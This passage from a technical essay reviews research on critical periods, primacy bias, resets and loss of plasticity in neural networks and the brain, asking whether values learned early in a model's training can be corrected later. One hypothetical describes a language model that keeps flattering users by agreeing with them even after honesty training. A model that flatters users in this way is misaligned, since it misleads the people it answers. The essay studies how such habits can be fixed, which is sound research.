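A score of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 means only to the right, and 0 means equally to both. In a normal network the scores clustered around 0. When one half had been blurred for a long time early in training, they clustered at the end of the scale for the half that had always been sharp. Accuracy fell much less than one would expect from this change, because one half of a picture is usually enough to recognise a cat or a truck.

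This can happen even when both halves are sharp. In another experiment, the two halves came from different pictures during the deficit, and the network had to name the object in one of them, chosen at random. This resembles a squint, in which each eye works but the two point at different things. After a long deficit, most units responded to only one half and few combined the two, even after the network had gone on to train on matching halves.

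The damage was greater when the task required both views. Kleinman and colleagues trained another network to recognise 400 kinds of action from two frames of a video, which together reveal motion. A temporary early mismatch between the frames reduced final accuracy by up to 20 percent. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames, and then to name the action, was much less affected by such a mismatch. In reconstruction, one frame can help fill in the other, so learning from one does not make the other redundant. The result suggests the training objective can prevent crowding out even when the early data are bad.

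### What this predicts for corrected values

If values behaved like features in the two-pathway model, a late correction would produce the right conduct in every situation, and the history would be visible only inside the network. Similarly, Wiesel's monkey regained fairly good sight in one eye, although its cortex still responded little to that eye. The difference could still matter if later training or damage disabled the part that produces most of the output. In the two-layer example, losing A would remove 99 percent of the output, compared with half in a balanced network.

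The matrix completion results lead to a more worrying prediction. Suppose a language model first learns to agree with its users, and its developers later train it on examples of honest answers. If the user is right in most of those examples, the model can usually answer correctly by agreeing, so it makes few errors that would teach it honesty. It would do well on similar examples and still agree with users who are wrong. More training on the same examples would not help. Adding examples in which the honest answer contradicts the user would help, and the results with 3,000 and 4,000 entries suggest that enough of them could work even late in training.

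Developers could test this by giving copies of one model the same number of corrective examples, while varying the share in which the old priority gives the wrong answer. If crowding out is the main obstacle, that share should affect the result more than the timing of the correction does. Developers would have to test the copies in new kinds of situations, because a model that still relied on a brittle old priority would give the right answers in familiar ones.

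Linear networks are a limited guide to such cases. They cannot represent a rule that depends on a combination of circumstances, such as that bluffing is acceptable in poker but not in a sale, unless the input already encodes the combination. The exact equations also assume small training steps and specially arranged starting weights. The lopsided internal structure also appears in nonlinear networks, but the prediction that the output will become correct holds less well for them. Kleinman and colleagues argue that deep linear networks eventually discard a poor early solution, while nonlinear ones can remain stuck with it. In matrix completion, however, even linear networks keep a poor early solution when the later data are too sparse to rule it out.

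## Early overfitting in reinforcement learning and the effect of resets

In the experiments so far, researchers supplied the training data, so what a network learned did not affect what it saw next. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that controls a simulated robot, gathers its own data. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures success. Training adjusts the agent's weights to increase the reward. An early mistake can make its later data less useful, because a robot that has learned to lie motionless collects little experience of walking.

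Many agents store their past steps in a replay buffer, which records each situation, the action taken, the reward and what happened next. After every new step, the training program draws random records from the buffer and updates the agent's networks on them. Making several updates per step lets the agent learn more from each record, which helps when experience is slow or expensive to collect. But older records have been available for more updates, so the agent has trained on them more often than on recent ones.

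Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning agents tend to overfit their first experiences and then learn badly from later ones. They called this the primacy bias, after people's tendency to generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to the rest.

### Heavy priming

Their first experiment, heavy priming, tested an extreme case of the bias. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. SAC trains an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent collected 100 data points, and the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those alone before returning to ordinary training, with one update per step. After almost a million more steps,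 the agent still had not recovered.

SAC normally uses a constant learning rate, so the shrinking update steps that explained much of the damage from blurred images are an unlikely cause here. Penalising large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths tested.

Real agents aren't normally trained this way, so the second experiment used a milder setting of nine updates per step from the start. This agent also performed poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected the experience it needed but could not learn from it. In another task, which involved swinging up a pole and rarely gave rewards, a failing agent had reached the goal in about 2 percent of its attempts and still made no progress.

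### Erasing the weights and keeping the records

Nikishin and colleagues proposed resets as a remedy. The agent trains as usual and stores its experience in a buffer. At fixed intervals, the training program replaces the weights in the last layers of the agent's networks with new random values but keeps the buffer. Training then resumes without a catching-up period. Performance collapses after each reset, but in one running task it returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. The reset agent learns from a large and varied buffer, whereas the original agent had to start with a handful of records.

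The best amount of the network to reset depended on the task. SAC used small networks that took the robot's state directly as input, and the researchers could reset them completely every 200,000 steps. They reset the last three of seven layers for DrQ, an algorithm that learns from camera images. For SPR, which plays Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably harmed performance. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that much of what SPR learns about the games is stored in its lower layers.

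Keeping the replay buffer was essential, because when the researchers emptied it at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. Giving the reset layers new random weights worked about as well as restoring the random weights they had started with. The problem therefore came from what training had done to the weights, not from unlucky initial weights.

The researchers reported interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On 26 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, resets raised SPR's score from 0.380 to 0.478. On robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, SAC rose from 501 to 656 and DrQ from 569 to 762. Each figure is the best that the algorithm achieved over several settings, and SAC's best settings with and without resets were different. The number of updates per step mattered a great deal, as SAC's scores show:

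| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, the agent got worse with every increase in the number of updates per step, whereas with resets it improved up to 32 updates and then declined slowly. At one update per step, resets appear to hurt performance, although the margins of error overlap. Lyle and colleagues also note that agents that take four steps for every update benefit little, if at all, from resets. The damage that resets undo thus seems to come from repeated training on scarce early data, and an agent that has trained only lightly on that data has little to gain from a reset.

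### Runaway reward estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, doubt that overfitting is the main problem. They blame the way the critic learns. The critic cannot wait to see all the future reward that an action brings, so it trains towards a target that includes its own estimate for the next step:

target = reward now + 0.99 × estimated reward after the next action

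If the critic overestimates an action that the agent has never tried, the error enters the critic's training target. The critic then raises its estimate for the current action, which raises other targets. Normally the agent would soon try the overrated action and find that it is poor, but during priming it collects no new data. Researchers call these estimates values, in a sense unrelated to ethics, and call their runaway growth value divergence.

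Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on an easier task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 data points and updated the agent 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times. The critic's estimates grew far too large, even for actions in the buffer. An overfitted critic should be inaccurate only on data it has not trained on, but this one was also inaccurate on its training data. Primed agents could still learn, though they needed a long time and many samples, and a few remained stuck. This does not refute the earlier finding of permanent damage, because the task was simpler and the agent had ten times as much data.

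To test their explanation, they made the agent stay close to actions already in the buffer during priming. The estimates grew much less, though still too much. They then changed the critic so that it divided the output of its second-to-last layer by its length:

normalised features = features / ‖features‖

With this change, only the last layer can make an estimate large. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with the modified critic began to learn at once, without a reset. On a set of standard tasks, agents with normalisation did about as well with eight updates per step as agents with resets did with 32. Normalisation had a greater advantage on a simulated dog, which is especially hard to control. Agents with resets did no better than chance on it, while agents with normalisation did well even with one update per step. A reset helps little if the agent has never earned any reward, because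 its buffer then holds no rewarded experience to learn from.

This is good evidence that diverging value estimates cause much of the failure, but they are not the whole cause, because resets still improved the normalised agents at 32 updates per step. Hussing and colleagues also saw estimates diverge late in ordinary training, so they suspect that the trigger is narrow experience rather than early experience as such. If so, the primacy bias is only loosely related to a critical period, since the same damage could occur at any point in training. The bias might also matter less for language models, because much of their reinforcement learning scores complete answers and does not rely on value estimates trained on their own predictions.

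### Whether agents still need resets

Better network designs have since replaced resets in some settings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the weights and features at a fixed length throughout training. On 57 control tasks, their agents improved with larger networks and more updates, without resets. They object that resets discard useful information and require a lot of computation in large models. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) adds that nobody fully understands why resets work. Other researchers have tried to make resets less disruptive. In *AltNet* (2025), two networks take turns, with one controlling the agent while the other relearns after its reset, which avoids the usual drop in performance.

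Resets may still be the better remedy when observations are unreliable. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to what SAC agents observed in three robot tasks. Across the tasks, resets alone beat both normalisation layers alone and the two methods combined. The advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew with the noise. The agents' ability to learn fell most sharply near the start of training, but in the hardest setting, runaway reward estimates harmed the agents most. The experiments used only five runs per setting, and neither remedy helped on the easiest task. The normalisation was weaker than that used by Lee and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict.

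Researchers who know which fault to prevent can do so without erasing anything. A reset is less precise, but it can remove several faults at once, including units that have stopped responding and other causes of lost plasticity, even when nobody has identified them.

### The same bias in language models

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated heavy priming on a language model with three billion parameters, using preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. After 200 updates on one small batch, the model trained normally on the rest of the data, but its mathematics scores never caught up with those of an unprimed model. This is weaker evidence of permanence than the robot experiment, because the language model had only the rest of one dataset in which to recover, while the robot had almost a million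 updates, ten times as many as it had received in priming. The researchers' standard setup also lowers the learning rate during training, which may have slowed the language model's recovery.

Too much imitation can have a similar effect on later reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs. Before reinforcement learning, the two versions solved about the same share of test problems (15.2 and 15.8 percent), but the 32-epoch version's next-word probabilities were far more concentrated. That version then improved much less during reinforcement learning, and its weights changed less even though its gradients were larger. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the earlier test scores alone.

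In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat all of pretraining as the early experience. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits appearing much more often than others, and then rewarded the networks for correct answers. The more uneven the first stage had been, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits. In language models, reinforcement learning mostly improved performance on problems the model could already solve fairly often. It also left the model's internal features almost unchanged, whereas imitation training changed them considerably.

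Training on hard problems alone barely raised the model's scores on those problems, but it slightly widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of olympiad problems that it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 68.8 to 69.9 percent. Training on easy problems lowered the share to 66.4 percent. With longer training on hard problems, the model began to forget the easy ones.

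Slow progress on hard problems may have a different cause from the robot's failure, however. The robot had good evidence in its buffer and could not use it. A language model that almost never gives the right answer almost never receives a reward for it, so it may simply lack the evidence. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how training itself can create this shortage. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has an adjustable score that determines how likely it is, and

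change in score ∝ probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

When the best answer is less likely than a good one, the good one can therefore gain on it, much as the stronger pathway outgrew the weaker one in the two-pathway model. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least once in six attempts. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the best answer becomes extremely rare, and the model then needs an enormous number of steps to rediscover it. A fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this. It helps to measure the penalty from the current model instead and to keep updating that reference point. The researchers call this a reference reset, although it erases no weights.

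The evidence for a primacy bias in language models is thus suggestive but mixed, and most of it comes from models with only a few billion parameters. Larger models may be less vulnerable. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that in models with 100 million to one billion parameters, early pretraining on one kind of text can make it harder to learn another, and that this effect weakens as models get larger.

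### What a reset would cost a language model

If a bad value persisted for the same reason as the robot's bad habits, good examples alone would not correct it. The model could train on thousands of them and learn little, although a fresh network would learn well from the same data. Resetting some of the weights and retraining on the full record should correct it. If the value persisted through crowding out instead, enough contradicting examples should correct it without a reset.

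SAC can recover easily from resets because its networks are small and the replay buffer holds everything they need to relearn. A language model's weights contain its knowledge of grammar and chemistry and its way of dealing with people, and we can't assume that its values are confined to the last layer. Replacing many of the weights with random numbers would destroy knowledge along with values. Even if the developer still had the training text, the model would have to repeat much of its pretraining.

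Researchers therefore reset language models by moving their weights part of the way back to an earlier version:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × earlier weights

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems. The original model solved 37.7 percent of them. Their training method raised this to 41.7 percent without moving any weights back, and to 43.0 percent when they repeatedly moved one kind of weight matrix halfway back. Moving those matrices all the way back gave only 38.3 percent, and moving every layer halfway back gave 37.8 percent. A reset that is too deep or too broad can therefore erase almost all of the model's improvement since the earlier version.

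More selective erasure may remove less of what a model has learned. In their experiment on excessive imitation, Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged the overtrained model with its base version, then fully restored the earlier weights of the units that contributed most to the model's excessive certainty. Afterwards, reinforcement learning worked again, and the model kept much of what it had learned from imitation. To remove a value this way, a developer would need a similar way to identify the units that produce it.

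An earlier version also helps only if it lacks the bad value. Moving a model towards its pretrained version can undo something it picked up in post-training, but would preserve or even strengthen a value that came from pretraining. A reset has a similar limit when the training data is itself the problem. The robot's early records were accurate, and the harm came from training on them too often. But a reset model would learn the same value again from text that praises cruelty, so the developer would have to remove or outweigh that text before retraining.

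## Loss of the ability to learn after long training

The robot agents that needed resets had trained too often on a few early records. Networks can also become worse at learning after long training on plentiful, accurate data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns new material slowly or badly, however much it remembers of the old. In catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, training on new data destroys old skills, but the network may learn the new material very well.

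Loss of plasticity also differs from a critical period because it depends on the amount of earlier training and can occur even when the early data was entirely good. An experimenter could test for this difference by training two networks on the same material in opposite orders and then teaching both something new. The networks should learn it about equally well if only the amount of training matters, whereas the order should make a difference if early data has a special influence. The warm-started image classifiers are a borderline case, since a few epochs on part of a dataset were enough to harm them.

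### Thousands of small tasks

Psychologists described the problem around 2000, in networks much smaller than today's. The standard modern demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024). They used 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. They trained a single network on these tasks one after another. For each task, they went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then tested the network on 200 new images. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

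On the first tasks, the networks classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. This decline happened at every learning rate the researchers reported, although at some rates accuracy rose before it fell.

In a second experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to recognise the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, starting with five and adding five at a time. The old classes stayed in the training data, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after about 40 classes, and with all 100 it was 5 percent less accurate. The training program reset the learning rate to its full value at every addition, so the loss was not caused by a low learning rate, which is the simplest explanation of the damage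 from blurred images. The network was also as accurate on the first classes it learned as on the last, whereas a critical period would probably have produced a difference.

The worst failure occurred in reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The robot improved for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

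### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few units at a time while training continues. It adds the following steps to each ordinary update:

1. The program estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer, using a running average:

   utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

2. It sets aside recently replaced units, which need time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, they were safe for 1,000 updates.
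3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units, here one in 100,000, to a running count for each layer. When the count passes one, the program picks the unit with the lowest utility.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb the network's output. The unit's age and utility also return to zero.

In a layer of 512 units, this replaces about one unit every 200 updates. Replacing so few was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. The robot also kept improving, but in that experiment the researchers also added a mild penalty on large weights to make the method less sensitive to its settings. On the ImageNet pairs, a weight penalty alone, which is a very simple remedy, let networks keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Loss of plasticity is therefore avoidable, at least in networks of this size.

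Whether a network's loss of the ability to learn is permanent depends on what the experimenter does next. Dohare and colleagues describe the loss of variety among a network's units as irreversible under standard training. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count a network as having lost plasticity if it can't reduce its training loss as effectively as a randomly initialised one. They note that such a network could still get through the difficult region and recover.

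### Four causes and their remedies

The first possible cause is dormant units. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input becomes negative for every example, no gradient reaches its incoming weights and it stops learning. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks using handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each task. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units were dormant after 800 tasks.

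Lyle and colleagues found that many units die just after a task changes. The network is then confident in answers that have become wrong, and training first reduces its confidence in every answer. This produces large updates that can push a unit's input in the same direction for every example. A unit dies if its input becomes negative for every example. If the input becomes positive for every example, the unit stays alive but just copies its input, so the network is less able to represent complicated rules. Replacing dormant units treats only the first problem. Layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they average zero and have a standard spread, helps prevent both.

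Weights also tend to grow during long training, which lowers the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers. Weight decay limits this growth, but too much of it can do harm. In the robot experiment, it kept the weights too small for the robot to settle on good behaviour. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes pulling the weights towards their initial random values instead of towards zero, because a new network learns well.

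A third explanation is that the loss becomes more sharply curved, so only smaller training steps are safe. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that gradient descent can gradually sharpen the loss for new tasks as well as the current one. Lyle and colleagues tried penalising steep gradients and using training methods that adapt to curvature. They saw some gains on networks that already had layer normalisation, but neither method was consistently better than adding a weight penalty.

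Finally, the network's internal representations can collapse, so that many units carry nearly the same information. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer's outputs:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ )

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the layer's total variation that lies along its *k*th independent direction, measured by singular values. The effective rank is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares, and 2 if two directions have half each, however many units the layer contains. The effective rank fell as the networks lost plasticity.

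Lyle and colleagues studied a related collapse in the gradients. They calculated how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another. The change normally depends on how similar the examples are, but in networks that had lost plasticity, a step on one example changed the output on many unrelated ones. This makes it hard for the network to learn to treat them differently.

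Training a network to predict large numbers can cause this collapse. For example, if the reward is about 1 at every step, a reinforcement-learning critic may have to predict totals near 100. It learns the large part that all the predictions share, which outweighs the small differences between situations. The remedy is to have the critic choose among ranges of values instead of predicting one number. Language models already choose among tokens in pretraining, so this cause should matter less for them.

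### No single culprit

None of these causes is enough on its own to explain the loss of learning ability. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested weight size, dead units and the rank of the features as general explanations and found little support for them. In Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment, dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of learning ability worse but did not worsen any of their three warning signs.

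Lyle and colleagues argue that several independent faults can each cause the loss, so fixing one does not stop the others from causing it. They combined layer normalisation with a weight penalty and trained three kinds of network on series of 20 image tasks with changing labels and inputs. Accuracy tended to rise from task to task. On Atari games, however, the weight penalty interfered with learning. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also notes that the most successful remedies usually pair a weight penalty with another measure.

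Normalisation probably needs weight decay to preserve a network's ability to learn for long. Lyle and colleagues saw that networks with normalisation layers gradually declined as their weights grew. This may explain why Dohare and colleagues, who tested a form of normalisation without weight decay, found that it made the loss of learning ability worse in the long run. Most language models train with both normalisation and weight decay, so they should be better protected than the networks in the early experiments.

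### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Almost all the early evidence came from images, games or artificial text. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same loss in language models trained on real text. They built eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new English text. Each cycle used 40 billion tokens, and training ran for up to 48 cycles.

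After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They recorded its loss on unseen Vietnamese text throughout training and used the area under the loss curve as the score, so faster learning gave a lower score. They then discarded the copy, so the main model was never trained on Vietnamese. The learning rate stayed constant apart from a short warm-up at the start of each language.

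At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because other languages taught them something useful. Every model eventually began to get worse, and the larger ones generally did so later:

| Parameters (millions) | Training before the decline began (billion tokens) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 30 |
| 12 | 30 |
| 27 | 80 |
| 39 | 90 |
| 53 | 270 |
| 83 | 270 |
| 106 | 310 |
| 314 | 590 |

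Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to these results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

*P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts. Since the exponent is below one, doubling the size of a model multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by only about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. However, the formula is based on eight scattered points, and the 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times larger than any trained in the study.

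The measured changes were small. The 53-million-parameter model's best score was 0.5 percent better than its score after the first cycle, and the largest model's was just over 1.5 percent better. The later decline was so slight that differences between languages could hide it. Training the smallest model on one round of Russian instead of English just before the test worsened its Vietnamese score by 1.7 percent. The researchers therefore had to compare tests taken after similar languages and average neighbouring results to find where the decline began.

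A model may still learn well after its ability to learn starts to decline. The 27-million-parameter model began to decline after 80 billion tokens but did not fall below its first-cycle score until 320 billion. Even then, it was worse only than its own earlier performance, so it may still have learned Vietnamese faster than a new model would have.

The three smallest models also declined eventually when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages was not the whole cause. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its first score on the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched. The decline without switching makes the result relevant to ordinary pretraining, in which the model sees a broad mixture of text from the start.

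The commonly suspected causes did not explain the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-parameter model the share of such units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size shrank for a time after the decline had begun. Some attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use, began to spread their attention almost evenly or focus it on very few tokens, but neither change was consistently related to the decline. All these models had layer normalisation and weight decay, so these standard protections evidently reduce the loss of learning ability but do not fully prevent it.

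### When the data change gradually

Most plasticity experiments change the task abruptly, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) asked how much of the loss of plasticity comes from these abrupt changes. In one test, a small network memorised random labels for handwritten digits, and each new task replaced them with new random labels. When the changes were abrupt, the network's accuracy on the training images fell from 100 percent to chance within 50 tasks.

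Liu and Mou then made the change in steps. They faded out the old labels until every label was equally likely, then faded in the new ones. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with steps of 2 percent, but steps of 50 percent helped much less. They also trained a one-block language model on a series of ciphers, replacing each cipher's examples with the next one's a few at a time. The model's scores fell after about 12 tasks when the ciphers switched suddenly, but stayed stable with the smallest steps.

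They explain this by picturing the loss as a landscape. A sudden change can leave the weights in a poor valley of the new landscape, whereas under a gradual change the old valley moves slowly and the weights can follow it. Their proof assumes that each small change only distorts the landscape, so a solution as good as the old one always exists nearby. That assumption might hold for a word whose meaning drifts, but it is doubtful for a reversal of values.

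Lyle and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced random labels at different speeds. Changing 1 percent at a time did little harm, but changing 10 percent at a time caused a rapid decline, even though they replaced the same number of labels overall. Fading the labels may also help for a reason unrelated to speed, because it makes the network less confident before the new labels arrive, and overconfidence in old answers triggers the large, damaging updates. The cipher experiment avoids this objection because Liu and Mou mixed whole examples without softening the answers.

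Gradual change does not always prevent the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found it even in very small networks trained on a problem in which a single input bit flipped at long intervals. The language models trained on a steady mixture declined even though their task never changed. Making changes gradual thus seems to remove much of the loss seen in experiments with abrupt task changes, but not the loss that slowly builds up in ordinary training. For a developer correcting a model, this suggests mixing in the corrective text gradually instead of switching to it all at once.

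### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Longer pretraining can also make a language model perform worse after later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different points in one pretraining run and trained each to follow instructions. Before this step, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Its average performance had dropped to that of a model pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

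The experiments mostly point to fragility, rather than the resistance to change that the title suggests. When the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In some tests the longer-trained models also learned the new task less well, but their greater loss of existing abilities was the more general problem.

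Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula predicts a decline in billion-parameter models at about the point where OLMo-1B began to have problems, and they treat this agreement as support for the formula. But they measured how fast a model learns a new language, while Springer and colleagues mainly measured how much a model forgets, which weakens the comparison.

The reason for the fragility again seems to be curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that holds for small changes to a fully pretrained model:

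increase in old loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature in that direction

If the curvature doubles, fine-tuning that moves the weights equally far does twice the damage.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the rising curvature, or sharpness, to the falling learning rate in pretraining, because smaller steps let training settle in sharper regions of the loss surface. In two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning increased at the same point. They conclude that the falling rate, and not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, but acknowledge that the link between the rate and sharpness is a correlation.

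The number of tokens probably still matters. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their smaller models, yet the models trained on more tokens were more fragile. A falling learning rate may make the solution sharp, and longer training may make it sharper.

On this account, late training makes a model more changeable, which is almost the reverse of loss of plasticity. Rofin and colleagues say that overtrained models learn new features and forget old ones more quickly. The Vietnamese experiment kept the learning rate constant, so its models would not have sharpened in this way. That may be why their main problem was slower learning.

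Developers can reduce the fragility by fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that this preserved more of a model's abilities, even among models that fitted the new data equally well. But Springer and colleagues warn that too low a rate can stop the model from learning the new task properly.

Watts and colleagues changed the pretraining instead. Before each update, their training program moved the weights slightly in the direction that raised the loss, calculated the gradient there, and applied it to the original weights. This steers training towards flatter solutions. In a model with 60 million parameters, it cut the damage from fine-tuning on computer code by 80 percent. The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but using it only near the end also worked. A billion-parameter model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, with the method used for a final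 50 billion, forgot 31 percent less when it was later trained on mathematics. Raising the learning rate and shortening its final decay also helped their small models, even where these changes made the pretrained model slightly worse.

### Correcting a value late in a long run

If loss of plasticity were the main obstacle, correcting a value would get harder as total training grew. When the model had learned the value would not matter, because the difficulty would come from the network's current state. Good values such as kindness would be as hard to change as bad ones such as cruelty, so the loss of plasticity that hindered correction would also protect the model against later corruption.

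Developers could test this by copying a model at several points in pretraining and teaching each copy a new value at the same learning rate, using a good value for some copies and a bad one for others. If the later copies learned both good and bad values more slowly, loss of plasticity would be a plausible cause. If they learned new values easily but the values from their earliest text were hard to change, that would look more like a critical period. The developers would also have to check what each copy had forgotten, since a fragile model might learn the correction but lose other good behaviors.

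Some current models have probably passed the point where the decline begins. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula from the language experiment puts the start of the decline at about 10 trillion tokens for a model of that size and about 80 trillion for a model with 100 billion parameters. The second estimate is little better than a guess, because a model that size is 300 times larger than any in the experiment.

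Even past that point, the loss would probably matter little. It was about one percent of the speed of learning an entire language, and correcting a value should usually require less new learning than that. The fragility that Springer and colleagues found is a more practical concern, because a correction strong enough to change a bad value could also damage good ones. Watts and colleagues' results suggest that much of this damage can be prevented.

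Models that keep learning for years after release would face many more changes in their data than pretraining involves, and the walking robot's collapse suggests that long reinforcement learning could be especially risky. Continual backpropagation might keep such a model able to learn, but it replaces the units that contribute least on average. A value that matters only in rare emergencies could depend on those units, and nobody has tested whether it would survive their replacement.

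## How sensitive periods close and reopen in the brain

Long training can reduce a network's ability to learn, but only as a side effect. The brain also grows structures that restrict its plasticity. When experimenters removed some of these structures in animals, some plasticity returned, so an adult brain that has stopped changing may still be able to change. Correcting values learned early depends partly on whether similar structures restrict social circuits, and on what an adult would learn if those restrictions were lifted.

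### Inhibitory cells, nets and myelin

Researchers know most about sensitive periods in the visual cortex. In mice, the visual cortex's sensitivity to the closing of one eye peaks at about 28 days of age and ends at 35 to 40 days, according to *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*. This sensitive period lasts longer in cats and primates. Knudsen explains that experience cannot shape a circuit until the circuit has reliable input, enough excitatory and inhibitory connections to process it, and the cellular machinery for changing those connections.

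Plasticity depends on inhibitory connections, which make other neurons less active. The most important ones come from parvalbumin cells, fast-firing neurons named after a protein they contain. *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* describes how the maturing cells allow the inputs from the two eyes to compete, which opens the critical period. When one eye is closed, the cells' inhibition weakens and then rebounds, and *A high-dimensional atlas of parvalbumin interneuron soma morphology* notes that the cortex's shift towards the open eye depends on these brief changes.

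Sensitive periods begin in sequence partly because parvalbumin cells mature at different times in different brain areas, according to *From early-life fluoxetine exposure to lifelong, sex-specific behavioral changes*. Knudsen writes that the periods for simple processing end before those for complex processing, because higher circuits need reliable input from lower ones, and expects the same of social development. If there is a sensitive period for values, it would therefore probably end later than the one for basic vision.

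Parvalbumin cells also help end the period. A dense mesh of sugar chains and proteins, called a perineuronal net, forms around them. *Synaptic and Circuit Mechanisms Shaping Neurodevelopmental and Psychiatric Outcomes* describes how the nets regulate these cells' activity and hold existing synapses (the contacts between neurons) in place. Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, and astrocytes, a type of support cell, also seem to stabilise circuits.

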